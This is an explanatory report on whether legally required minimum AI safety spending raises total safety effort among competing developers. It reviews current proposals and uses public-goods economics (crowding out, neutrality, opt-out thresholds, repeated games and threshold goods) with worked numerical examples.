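# Whether mandated minimum safety spending raises total safety effort among competing AI developers

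## What would a minimum safety-spending rule require of AI developers?

AI safety work aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act in ways their makers never intended. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do some of this work and largely decide for themselves how much. A minimum safety-spending rule would require each developer it covers to devote at least a set amount to safety, or at least a set share of its research budget or its compute (the computing power, on specialised chips, that it uses to train and run models). That amount or share is the required minimum.

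Supporters of such a rule hope it would raise total safety effort, meaning the combined safety spending of all developers, which is different from how much safety the money buys. That increase is uncertain because developers compete, and a rule that raises one company's spending may change what the others do.

### The proposals

The best-known call for a minimum comes from the researchers Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. They asked major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use, but did not ask lawmakers to enforce the fraction. They described this share as comparable to what those bodies spend on making models more powerful, and cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. The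 work they would count includes overseeing models that produce false but convincing output, understanding models' inner workings, testing for dangerous abilities, defending against misuse, and reducing bias. A third of the budget is easier to reach with a list this broad than with a narrow one.

California has come closer to a legal mandate. In October 2026, State Senator Josh Becker proposed the Frontier AI Safety Act. According to *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*, from the public radio station KALW, the act would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report those investments publicly and undergo independent verification. KALW did not give the percentage, and none has become public since. Becker was then hosting a forum with AI experts on what safety research companies already do and what is missing, which suggests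 that the percentage was still undecided.

It is also unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced. According to KALW's headline, Becker is about to introduce it, but the story describes it as already introduced. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the state legislature returns on 7 December 2026. Becker most likely announced a bill in October but had not yet filed it, though this is unconfirmed.

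*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the online forum LessWrong in November, proposes that developers commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a rising share after that. The index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. On ptd's figures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stands at 169. The 25% is the midpoint of the 20–30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost that ptd says goes into safety. To reach 205, ptd compares the damage from Chernobyl, estimated at $700 billion, with the damage from the worst AI attack so far, estimated at $3–6 billion, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index. Getting from the smaller figure to the larger takes about seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points, which would bring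 the score from 169 to between 203 and 208.

ptd admits that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate, and nobody should lean on the result. The proposal makes more sense as an opening bid. ptd concedes that 25% is not enough and defends it as a figure that companies might actually accept and that would set a precedent. Here too the request is for company commitments, or failing that for government pressure on companies to make them.

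Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) go further in *How to pace the US frontier* and propose a true mandate. They write for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, and aim to slow AI development. One of their options would require developers to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and at least 25% to "transparent" safety work. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including private research on stronger models. The government would adjust both minimums as it measured what the models could do. Lifland and colleagues developed the ideas in less than a week and call them tentative.

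None of these proposals is law.

### A share of what?

The proposals set the minimum as a share of different things. Bengio and colleagues use research budgets, while ptd and Lifland and colleagues use compute. KALW's account of Becker's bill refers only to "research", which could mean money, staff or chips. A team that studies how models work internally might cost a lot in salaries but use little compute, so the same developer could pass a budget test and fail a compute test.

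Whether the rule fixes a share or an amount also matters. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of keeping AI systems far more intelligent than people under control (Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). The pledge was for a fixed amount, because it referred to a stock that already existed, though people often remember it as a fifth of OpenAI's compute. If a developer's compute doubles every year, a fifth of today's stock is 1.25% of the stock four years from now. A share of current compute would grow with the stock. In a scenario used by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, total compute doubles every six months, so the compute provided by a constant 5% safety share also doubles every six months.

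Someone would also have to check that companies comply. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work for compute. Each company would log every job its chips run, recording the hours of chip time, the type of work, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. The company would weight the different kinds of chip, sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen argue that this basic scheme would fail if companies had strong reasons to cheat, and that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. They focus mainly on a ceiling on capabilities research, which in their illustration falls from 66% of compute to 20%.

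A safety minimum requires auditors to make a finer distinction, because they must separate safety work from everything else that is not capabilities work. Gan notes that chips are easy to count and that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, and even honest safety research can make models more capable. A loose definition encourages relabelling, in which developers book existing or unrelated work as safety spending.

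Lifland and colleagues avoid this problem by having auditors check that the developer has published all the code and outputs from that part of its compute, with limited exceptions. The auditors would not judge whether the work counts as safety. A company that hid capabilities research there would be giving it to its rivals. The rule would then cover only research that a developer can publish, a limitation that matters later in this report.

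Requiring a safety share also leaves open which other use of compute the developer cuts. In Gan's model, all compute goes to capability research, safety research or customers, so a larger safety share must come from the other two. Taking compute from customers gives them less service but keeps stronger models on schedule, while taking it from capability research delays those models. Gan assumes a starting split of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, which is not based on measurements of any real company.

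In Gan's model, a regulator diverts extra compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, and customers lose about two months' worth of services in total. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts out less worried. These figures depend entirely on the risk judgments that went into the model. The model also has only one developer and represents competition as a fixed deadline, so it can show why extra safety spending might be worth having, but not whether a rule would increase spending across an industry.

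### Spending rules and safety standards

All of these proposals would set a minimum for what developers put into safety. A safety standard instead sets how safe a model must be, or what a developer must demonstrate before releasing one, and leaves the developer to decide how much to spend. A company that finds a cheap way to make its model safe can keep the savings under a standard, but must keep spending under a spending rule. A company that has spent the required 25% complies with the spending rule even if its model is still dangerous.

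Lifland and colleagues call compute minimums imperfect proxies for the real goal, which is lower risk. They would prefer a limit on risk itself, such as less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. But they think a risk limit would take longer to prepare and be more exposed to an incompetent or ill-intentioned government, because outside assessors would have to estimate the risk and their estimates would be partly subjective. Another reason for caution, from Bengio and colleagues, is that current tests can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. If regulators cannot measure risk, there is a case for regulating something they can count, such as safety spending.

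The 25% in ptd rests on a comparison with nuclear power. Regulators license nuclear plants against safety requirements, not a spending quota, and the share of capital that plants spend on safety is what meeting those requirements costs. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that a quota of the same size would buy the same safety.

Governments have so far mostly relied on standards and oversight. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). According to Wiblin, the state's recommendations of November 2026, which Governor Gavin Newsom ordered in September, call for binding safety standards, state-licensed independent evaluators and a power to shut models down. The White House accord that six technology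 executives signed in September is voluntary and centres on internal and external auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in Congress. All three would set up a new regulator with a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. The paper does not mention a safety-spending minimum in any of them.

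Two of these plans address inputs. California's recommendations would make companies report quarterly how they divide their compute, and would let the state cap the share used for AI systems doing AI research. The SAFE AI Act, one of the three federal proposals, would let a federal AI centre set bounds on the inputs to frontier development. Both plans would allow limits on dangerous inputs, but neither would set a minimum for safety spending, although such a minimum would require records like the quarterly compute reports.

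### Why developers may spend too little

A government doesn't need to force companies to spend money on things that pay for themselves. The usual argument that safety is different starts from the idea of a public good, such as a stable climate, which benefits everyone regardless of who paid for it and isn't used up when one person benefits. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply this idea to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The benefits of safety spread to everyone, so no company can capture them all, but the company that does the work bears the costs. Each developer is therefore tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from the safety that others pay for without contributing.

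Suppose that a piece of published safety research costs 1 and is worth 0.5 to each of three developers. Together they gain 1.5, so the research is worth doing. But a developer that pays for it alone spends 1 to get 0.5, so one that considers only its own return will wait for another to pay, and if all three wait, nobody does the research.

Private companies could still provide some safety research under this argument. If one developer stood to gain 1.2 from the research, it would pay for all of it, and the other two would benefit without paying. Blomquist and colleagues make a similar point about states, using the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group" whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. A very large AI developer might be in that position for some kinds of safety research.

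A bigger complication is that "safety" covers two different kinds of spending. Shared safety research produces results that rivals can also use. For example, any developer can apply a published method for reading what is going on inside a model without limiting another's use of it. Own-system safeguards, such as testing a model before release or delaying its development, make only the developer's own models safer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in November 2026 that his company had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

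Whether safety research helps only the developer that does it or others too depends partly on whether that developer shares its results. If a company keeps a method for interpreting models to itself, only that company benefits, however useful the method would be to others. Developers can have good reasons for secrecy besides commercial ones. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety advances are closely tied to advances in capability, so sharing them may spread those capabilities too.

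A developer's safeguards on its own system also protect outsiders. If a model helps someone bring down a power grid, most of the people who suffer will have no connection with the developer. So a developer may well do too little testing because it ignores harm to outsiders. This differs from free-riding, since the developer has no rival's testing to rely on.

Whether a required minimum raises total safety effort depends largely on whether the money goes to shared research or to safeguards for a company's own systems. If a rule makes one company pay for useful research and publish it, its rivals get the result for free and have less reason to fund their own. The required spending may then replace spending that was already happening. Safeguards don't have this effect, because a rival's longer testing doesn't make a company's own model safer and so gives it no excuse to test less. The rule can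 still affect the company through competition. If a rival must stop to test, the company might try to overtake it, or might feel less need to hurry.

A rule that requires only "safety" spending lets each developer choose between safety work on its own products and shared research. A developer that must spend the money anyway has an obvious motive to spend it on its own products. The publication requirement in Lifland and colleagues' plan would remove that choice and steer all the required spending towards shared research, where the risk of crowding out other people's spending is greatest.

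### The arithmetic if nobody reacts

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, voluntarily spend 2, 8 and 20 on safety. A law then sets a minimum of 5. Assume for now that each developer changes its spending only as much as the law requires.

| Developer | Spending with no rule | Required minimum | Spending with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Total safety effort | 30 | | 33 |

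The total rises from 30 to 33, and the whole increase comes from A. The minimum is binding only for A, meaning it is higher than what A would otherwise have spent. In general, each developer spends its old amount or the minimum, whichever is larger, so the total rises by the sum of the shortfalls. A minimum of 10 would also bind B and bring the total to 40. A minimum of 2 or less would change nothing.

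A rule that requires a minimum share of the research budget can bind a different company than one that requires a minimum amount. If A, B and C have research budgets of 10, 80 and 400, their safety spending of 2, 8 and 20 amounts to shares of 20%, 10% and 5%. A spends the least on safety but has the highest share, and C has the lowest. A required share of 10% doesn't affect A or B but makes C double its safety spending to 40, for a total of 50, if C keeps its budget at 400. C could also comply by cutting its research budget to 200 and still spending 20 on safety. That might please someone who wants to slow AI development, but it would leave total safety effort unchanged.

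Even in the simple table, the gain is easily lost. B and C account for 28 of the original 30, and the rule doesn't require them to spend any more. If C cuts its spending by 3, or 15%, the increase is gone. The rule guarantees a total of only 15, three times the minimum of 5, which is half of what the developers spent before it. But B and C chose to spend 8 and 20 when they were free to spend nothing, so the total will fall only if A's extra 3, or the official minimum of 5, gives them a reason to spend less.

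## When does a required minimum only replace voluntary spending?

If A's extra 3 buys shared safety research that B and C were going to pay for themselves, they have a reason to spend less. Economists call the resulting fall in voluntary spending crowding out. Safeguards for a developer's own systems don't cause it, so the figures of 2, 8 and 20 now stand for shared research alone. Suppose also that each unit of spending adds to that research, but a little less than the unit before.

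### The neutrality theorem

Under some conditions crowding out is complete, meaning that each required dollar replaces a voluntary one. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution* (Warr, 1983) proved that shifting income among people who already pay for a public good leaves the total they provide unchanged, even if some of them value it much more than others. This result is called the neutrality theorem. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended it and showed that it holds only for small shifts among contributors, because larger ones change who contributes and therefore the total. The same reasoning applies when a government taxes the contributors and spends the money on the public good, which is closer to a safety mandate.

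Suppose developers A, B and C spend 2, 8 and 20 on safety research, and each is content with its own amount given what the other two spend. The government then takes 2 from each and spends the 6 on the same kind of research. Suppose A and B respond by cutting their spending by 2 each. C has 2 less money, but others now fund 12 of research instead of 10 (6 from B and 6 from the government). If C cuts its own spending from 20 to 18, total research spending is still 30 and C has as much money left for everything else as before. Before the levy, C could have afforded every combination it can afford now, and it chose this one, so it has no reason to choose differently. The same reasoning applies to A at 0 and B at 6, so the government's spending leaves the total unchanged.

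Let w be a developer's budget, R what everyone else spends on research, G total research spending, and x the money the developer keeps for other things. The developer can choose any G and x that satisfy G + x = w + R, as long as G is at least R. The levy lowers w by 2 and raises R by 2, so w + R stays the same, and so does the developer's choice.

Warr proves the theorem by adding up everybody's budget. What a contributor spends on other things depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good, so individual incomes drop out of the sum and only the group's total income remains. It therefore doesn't matter who holds the money. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, prove a version of the theorem for several private goods. They also assume that a contributor with more money would want more of the public good. This ensures that there is only one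 equilibrium (a set of choices in which each party is doing the best it can, given what the others do), so the contributors can't end up in another one with a different total.

The theorem holds only if each developer cares about the total and the money it has left, not about who paid for the research. Each must also already spend something, and the levy must not exceed that amount. A levy of 5 would break this condition because A spends only 2. Warr (1982), in *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity*, had found the same limit in charitable giving. Donors cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the state transfers to the poor, so the transfers add nothing until private giving reaches zero.

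Warr also assumed a single public good with a single price, whereas safety research covers several fields. But according to Faias and colleagues, the economists Cornes and Itaya later showed that neutrality can survive when some contributors fund more than one field. Suppose A funds only research on models' inner workings, C funds only tests for dangerous abilities, and B funds both. If the government moves money from A to C, then A spends less on the first field, C spends more on the second, and B shifts money from the second to the first, leaving total spending on each field unchanged.

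Price effects are a more serious problem. According to *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good*, the theorem fails if contributors take into account how their contributions change the relative prices of other goods. A company that buys a large share of the world's AI chips may be unable to ignore these effects the way a household giving to charity can.

### From a levy to a minimum

A required minimum differs from a levy because a developer's own spending counts towards it. If everyone already spends more than the minimum, nobody has to change their spending. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, used a game of this kind, in which three players hold seven tokens each and the only equilibrium is for each to contribute three. Requiring everyone to contribute at least two does not change that equilibrium.

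A minimum of 5 is different because A would rather spend 2. The theorem assumes that everyone affected can undo the change, and A can't, so it doesn't prove that a binding minimum is useless. Whether the total rises depends on what B and C do.

In the extreme case, developers cut voluntary spending enough to offset the required minimum completely, so total safety spending does not rise. Suppose each developer wants the total to reach 30 and no more. One payoff with this property is 30 ln G − g, where G is total spending, g is the developer's own spending and ln is the natural logarithm. An extra unit of research is then worth 30/G to each developer and costs 1, so it is worth buying only until G reaches 30. The developers could split the 30 in any way, including 2, 8 and 20.

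With a minimum of 5, A raises its spending from 2 to 5, B and C together cut 3, and the total is still 30. With a minimum of 8, A rises to 8, B stays at 8 and C drops to 14, so the total is again 30. Any minimum below 10 gives the same total. At 10, each developer spends exactly the minimum and none can cut further. A minimum of 12 raises the total to 36 because all three must spend more than they would choose.

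A law could therefore bind A, cost it money and be fully obeyed by everyone without funding any additional research. With a minimum of 8, the only effect is that A pays 6 that C used to pay. To raise total spending in this case, the minimum has to exceed the average of what developers spend voluntarily, which is 10, and not just the lowest amount, which is 2.

### Partial crowding out

Few companies are likely to have such a hard target. More plausibly, B and C would cut back somewhat in response to A's extra research. Let b be the amount a developer cuts for each unit the others add. In the extreme case b is 1, and if nobody reacts it is 0.

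Suppose a rule forces one developer to spend D more, and m other developers remain free to adjust. If each of them cuts c, then any one of them sees the others add D, minus the cuts of the remaining m − 1. Its own cut is therefore

c = b × (D − (m − 1)c), which gives c = bD / (1 + (m − 1)b).

The total rises by D minus all m cuts:

Rise in total = D(1 − b) / (1 + (m − 1)b).

With two free developers, b = 0.5 and D = 6, each free developer cuts its spending by 2, which is half of the 6 − 2 = 4 that the others add on net. The two cuts sum to 4, so total spending rises by 6 − 4 = 2.

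| Cut per unit that others add (b) | Rise in total, 2 free developers | Rise in total, 5 free developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Total spending rises less when there are more free developers, because their combined cut is larger even though each cuts less. The formula stops applying once a developer has cut to the minimum, because the law prevents further cuts. In the earlier example, with a minimum of 5 and b = 0.5, A adds 3 while B and C cut 1 each. They end at 5, 7 and 19, for a total of 31, compared with 33 if B and C did not react.

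The model behind the neutrality theorem also gives an idea of how large b might be. To a developer that already pays for research, research that rivals provide free is as good as a budget increase of the same size. Suppose the developer would put 30% of any budget increase into research. If its rivals spend 10 more on research, it wants total research spending to rise by only 3, so it cuts its own spending by 7 and b is 0.7. In general, b is 1 minus the share of a budget increase that the developer would put into research.

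AI developers may put only a small share of any extra budget into shared safety research. Gan's model, for instance, assumes a starting point of 5% of compute for all safety work. If a developer put 5% of extra budget into shared research, b would be 0.95, and with two free developers a forced increase of 6 would raise the total by only about 0.15. On these assumptions, a binding minimum raises total spending almost as little as in the extreme case. The weak assumption is that a company spending 5% on safety does so only because it wants the world to have more research.

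For any b from 0 up to but not including 1, the total rises, but by no more than the forced amount. It can't fall, because B and C cut back only when there is more research than before. If the total had fallen, they would have a reason to spend more.

A fall therefore needs another cause. B and C might react to the number in the law and ignore A's research. C, for example, might decide that 5 is now all anyone expects of it and drop from 20 towards 5. B and C might also overreact to A's research, with b above 1, although a developer that wants more research when it has more money wouldn't do so in this model.

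Relabelling could have the same result. Suppose A books 6 of existing work as new safety research and spends nothing extra. If B and C believe A's accounts and each cut their safety spending by 2, the true total falls by 4. They would probably notice eventually that A had no new results, but they might notice late because research takes years to produce any.

The total might also fall because some developers escape the rule, or because the rule undermines an agreement that had kept spending high. When developers are racing, b can be negative, meaning each developer puts more effort into safety when its rivals do.

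### Spending for credit

People often give for reasons unrelated to the total given. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, lists social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the wish for a "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given something oneself. Someone with such motives values their own gift differently from a gift of the same size by the government or a neighbour, so Andreoni concludes that crowding out is incomplete.

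Companies may have motives similar to the "warm glow" that people get from giving. Publishing safety research can impress customers, regulators and the researchers a company wants to hire, and the staff who do the research learn from it. A company gets little of either benefit from a rival's paper.

A required minimum can replace less voluntary spending when part of each developer's benefit comes from its own spending. Suppose the earlier formula is changed so that three identical developers each receive 15 ln G + 5 ln g − g. Without a rule, each still spends 10, for a total of 30. If a rule makes only one of them spend 16, the other two drop to about 9 each, and the total rises to about 34. Under the original formula, they would drop to 7 each, and the total would stay at 30.

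The developers that most want the research done therefore cut back most when somebody else does it. A developer that spends only for its reputation wouldn't react. This is a slight problem for supporters of a minimum, because the companies with the best motives would account for most of the crowding out.

A minimum may also change how much credit a developer gets for its spending. If outsiders give credit only for what exceeds the legal minimum, C gets credit for 15 of the 20 it spends. C might then spend more to restore its lead or decide that the lead is no longer worth the money, and warm glow alone doesn't determine which.

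Experiments suggest that both motives are at work. Among Andreoni's subjects, for instance, crowding out was 71.5%.

### When developers can refuse

The cases so far assume that every developer must obey the minimum. Chessa and Loiseau (2024), in *Enhancing voluntary contributions in a public goods economy*, study a softer rule under which each person must contribute either nothing or at least the minimum. Some charities already set such a minimum for donations. An AI version might be a pledge like the one ptd proposes, which developers could either sign, committing 25% of their compute, or decline. A law could work similarly if developers could avoid it by moving their research elsewhere.

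In this model, everyone benefits equally from the total contribution, and each extra unit adds less benefit than the last. Each person's burden grows at an increasing rate as they contribute more. A minimum below the smallest existing contribution changes nothing. A higher minimum raises the smallest contributions. Others may cut back, but Chessa and Loiseau prove that the total still rises until the minimum reaches a critical level, where the most reluctant contributor is indifferent between contributing and quitting. If all contributors are alike, at least one quits when the minimum exceeds that level.

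Going too far can have a large effect. In an illustrative example, three identical developers each receive a benefit of 219 times the square root of total spending, and each has a cost equal to the square of its own spending. The numbers are chosen so that each developer spends 10 when there is no rule.

| Minimum for those who take part | Developers taking part | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 30 |
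| 15 | 3 | 45 |
| 17 | 2 | 34 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 |
| 21 | 1 | 21 |

At a minimum of 15, all three developers stay. A developer that quit would save a cost of 225 but lose about 270 of benefit, because the total would drop from 45 to 30. The critical minimum, above which developers start to quit, is about 16.9. At 17, one developer quits, since the other two will still provide 34. At 21, a second one quits, which leaves a total of 21, less than the 30 that the three provided without a minimum.

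If contributors are all alike, the critical minimum also falls as their number grows, because each one's contribution matters less to the total and each loses less by quitting. A pledge that three large developers would accept might be too demanding for ten.

Chessa and Loiseau assume that people who contribute nothing before the rule still contribute nothing after it. A rule with an opt-out can therefore raise spending by people who already contribute a little, but not by complete free riders, whom a mandate would presumably aim to reach. Their critical minimum also gives some support to ptd's decision to choose a figure that companies might accept rather than one that would be enough. But they don't show that 25% is below the critical level, and nobody has estimated that level for AI developers.

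### When developers deal with each other repeatedly

In all of these models, the developers choose once. Real companies choose again every year, which can sustain more spending than any of them would choose on its own. Suppose they agree that each will spend a high amount, and that if anyone cheats, each will go back to spending what suits it individually. A developer that cheats saves money now but loses the benefits of cooperation later, so it will keep to the agreement if it is patient enough.

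İriş (2025), in *Minimum Contribution Requirement in an Infinitely Repeated Public Goods Game*, asks what a legal minimum does to such an agreement. He measures patience by the discount factor, which is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A developer cooperates if its discount factor is at least

(D − C) / (D − N),

where C is its payoff in each period from cooperating, D its payoff in the period when it cheats, and N its payoff in each period after cooperation has collapsed. A higher threshold means that cooperation is harder to sustain.

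A minimum affects this threshold in two ways. It helps cooperation by making cheating less profitable, because a developer that cheats still has to spend the minimum, so D falls. But it also harms cooperation by softening the punishment. After a collapse, everyone still has to spend the minimum and the cheater benefits from that, so N rises.

İriş finds that the second effect is stronger whenever the minimum lies between what the players would spend without cooperating and what they have agreed to spend. He couldn't prove this in general, but he checked it numerically for two families of payoff formulas and many group sizes, and found no exception. In most cases, the harm was greater when the agreement was more ambitious.

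İriş's calculation compares a higher binding minimum with a lower one, so it doesn't support his description of this as a result about introducing a minimum. Comparing a minimum with no minimum can give a different result, as the formula 30 ln G − g shows. Without cooperation, three developers spend 10 each. Suppose they agree to spend 20 each, for a total of 60. With no minimum, they need a discount factor of at least 0.42 to keep the agreement. With a minimum of 10, they need only 0.30, because a developer that breaks the agreement can no longer cut its spending to zero, and the punishment is as harsh as before. Raising the minimum further does make cooperation harder, as İriş finds. The required discount factor is 0.40 at a minimum of 15, which is still lower than with no minimum, and 0.46 at a minimum of 18, which is higher.

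In this example, a minimum lowers total spending when it is set just below the agreed level. If the developers' discount factor is 0.44, they can sustain a total of 60 with no rule or with a minimum of 15. With a minimum of 18, the agreement collapses, everyone spends 18, and the total falls to 54.

This matters only if developers already have an agreement they could lose. İriş accepts that an enforced minimum helps when the parties would otherwise fail to cooperate. The White House accord doesn't commit its signatories to a level of safety spending. If the developers have no private understanding about spending either, the example should start from 30, and a minimum of 18 raises the total to 54.

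## What changes if safety work pays off only past a threshold?

We have assumed so far that every unit of safety research adds something, if a little less than the unit before. Some safety work may not pay off like that. A method for keeping control of a very capable AI system could be close to useless until it works, however much developers have already spent on it. Economists call this kind of good a threshold public good. The group gets it if total contributions reach a set level and gets nothing otherwise.

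A threshold weakens the temptation to free ride, because a developer whose contribution is needed to reach it loses the whole benefit by holding back. But it also means that a mandated minimum can raise total safety effort without making anyone safer, if the total still falls short of the threshold.

### The threshold game

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, studied a simple version in which each person either makes a fixed contribution or doesn't. If enough people contribute, everyone gets the good, including those who contributed nothing. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, let people give any amount. In their example, neighbours get a streetlight if their contributions cover its cost, and otherwise they get their money back.

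Suppose safety work pays off only once four AI developers have spent a total of 100 on it, and reaching that threshold is worth 40 to each. Together they would gain 160 by spending 100, but none would spend 100 alone to gain 40.

This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody spends anything, because a developer that spent 40 alone would still be 60 short and would waste its money. In the other, spending adds up to exactly 100 and nobody pays more than 40. If each developer spends 25, one that cuts its spending by 1 saves 1 but loses 40, and one that adds 1 gains nothing. A split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 is also an equilibrium, so the developers have to settle who pays what as well as whether to pay. *Voting and Equilibrium Selection in Threshold Public Goods Games* (Feige, 2016) likens this to bargaining over how to divide a pie.

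Refunds make failure less likely. A developer that expects the others to spend nothing is strictly better off spending nothing too if there are no refunds, but with a full refund it loses nothing by making an offer. Bagnoli and Lipman give the example of two neighbours who each value a streetlight at 0.6, when it costs 1. Neither has reason to offer more than 0.6, so each can work out that an offer below 0.4 will never be enough. A slightly larger offer might be enough, and is refunded if it isn't. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that once players rule out such pointless offers and allow for small mistakes by others, they provide the good whenever its total value exceeds its cost.

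The proof assumes that everyone knows the cost and how much everyone else values the good. Even with refunds, the group can also fail to fund the good if players reason less carefully. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that every equilibrium in which players don't randomise survives when refunds are added, and new ones can appear. But where players do randomise, refunds raise the expected number of contributors.

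Nobody can refund safety research after the staff have done it. The nearest substitute for a refund is a conditional commitment, in which each developer promises to spend 25 if the other three sign as well. Signing then carries little risk, and no developer has a reason to leave, because one that quits saves 25 and loses 40. If the pledge asked for 34 each, three developers would be enough to reach the threshold, and the fourth could drop out without losing the 40.

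### What a minimum does to the game

Now suppose a law requires each of n developers to spend at least f. The threshold is T, and reaching it is worth V to each developer. If everyone stops at the minimum, total spending is nf and the gap is T − nf. A developer that closes the gap alone pays T − nf on top of its own minimum and gains V. It will want to do this if

T − nf < V, which means f > (T − V) / n.

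With four developers, a threshold of 100 and a value of 40, the cut-off is a mandated minimum of 15 each. It is an equilibrium for everyone to spend only the minimum if it is below 15, but not if it is above 15, because the remaining gap is then less than 40 and any one developer would rather close it than leave it open. At a minimum of 25, the required spending alone meets the threshold.

| Minimum for each developer | Total if all stop there | Gap to 100 | Worth closing alone? | Chance that nobody closes it |
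|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | No | |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | No | |
| 14 | 56 | 44 | No | |
| 16 | 64 | 36 | Yes | 87% |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | Yes | 40% |
| 24 | 96 | 4 | Yes | 5% |
| 25 | 100 | 0 | No gap | 0% |

With a minimum of 14, every developer can obey the law and total spending can rise from 0 to 56 without making the world any safer. Multiplying the condition by n gives the total the rule must raise, which is the threshold minus what one developer would pay by itself, here 100 − 40 = 60. Covering more developers lowers the minimum for each but doesn't change this total. The total falls if even one developer has more at stake. If one of the four valued success at 70, a minimum just above 7.5 would be enough.

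The last column shows why passing the cut-off doesn't guarantee that the threshold is met. With a minimum of 20, any developer would pay the missing 20 to gain 40, but each would prefer that another one paid. Suppose they can't talk to each other, and each either closes the whole gap or does nothing. If they all behave alike, each pays with a probability that makes paying and waiting equally attractive. Paying brings 40 − 20 = 20 for certain. Waiting brings 40 times the chance that at least one of the other three pays, so that chance must be one half. Each developer then pays about 21% of the time, and in about 40% of cases nobody does. The threshold is missed most of the time if the minimum is just above 15, and nearly always met if it is near 25.

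The cut-off of 15 assumes that developers don't get the minimum back if the project fails. If they got all their money back, a developer that closed the gap would also give up the refund of its minimum, and the cut-off would rise to (T − V) / (n − 1), or 20. Money spent on research isn't refunded, so 15 is the relevant figure. A developer must also be able to afford the gap. At a minimum of 16, the developer that closes it spends 52 in total, including its minimum.

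Minimums below 15 can still help by making cooperation less risky. Feige simplifies the game by assuming that the group has agreed how to split the cost and each member must decide whether to honour the agreement. Suppose the split is 25 each. With no rule, a developer risks 25 to gain 40, so it needs to be at least 62.5% confident that all three others will pay. With a minimum of 10, it has to spend 10 anyway and risks only another 15, so 37.5% confidence is enough.

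The same minimum could also do harm. If the developers were already reaching 100, they might carry on as before, or they might take 10 as the new norm and fall to a total of 40, which is also an equilibrium. If spending was split 40, 30, 20 and 10, a minimum of 20 would raise the lowest amount by 10 and let the others cut 10 between them, leaving the total at 100. The theory allows all these outcomes, so predicting which will occur requires evidence of how people actually behave.

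### Experiments with a known threshold

According to Feige, *Step returns in threshold public goods*, a review of many experiments by Croson and Marks (2000), found that groups succeed more often when the "step return" is higher. The step return is the total value of the good divided by the threshold, which for the four developers is 160 divided by 100, or 1.6. But Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) saw some groups reach the threshold repeatedly while others playing under the same conditions gave up and contributed nothing. Both kinds of equilibrium therefore occur in practice, and the costs and benefits aren't enough to predict which one a group will reach.

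In some experiments, failure causes a loss instead of a missed gain, which is closer to the worry about AI. Andrews, Delton and Kline describe one such "disaster game" in *Illustration of the threshold public goods game (3)*. Each player decides how much of their own money to give towards a group threshold. If the group falls short, everyone loses whatever they kept. Players don't get their contributions back in either case.

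Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied a version in which the loss is only probable, so the decision depends on how likely players think disaster is. If a fair share is half of a player's money, a player who pays it and sees the group succeed keeps the other half for certain. If nobody pays, each player keeps everything unless disaster strikes. On average, then, success is worth paying a fair share for only if the chance of disaster is above 50%. Gan's calculations used starting risks of 75% and 25%, and two AI developers that disagreed by that much could reach opposite conclusions about whether to pay toward the same threshold.

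No published experiment appears to combine a threshold with a minimum contribution that subjects can't refuse. The closest is in *Do clubs foster provision success?* (Bchir and Willinger, 2009), which tested a small fee for sharing in the benefit. Bchir and Willinger put 132 subjects from the University of Montpellier in groups of four for 25 rounds. Each subject received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or put them in a group account. If the account reached the threshold, every member received half a token for each token in it. If it fell short, the contributions were lost. In some groups, subjects had to contribute at least one token to get a share of the benefit.

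| Threshold | Success with no fee | Success with a one-token fee |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 41.3% | 73.5% |
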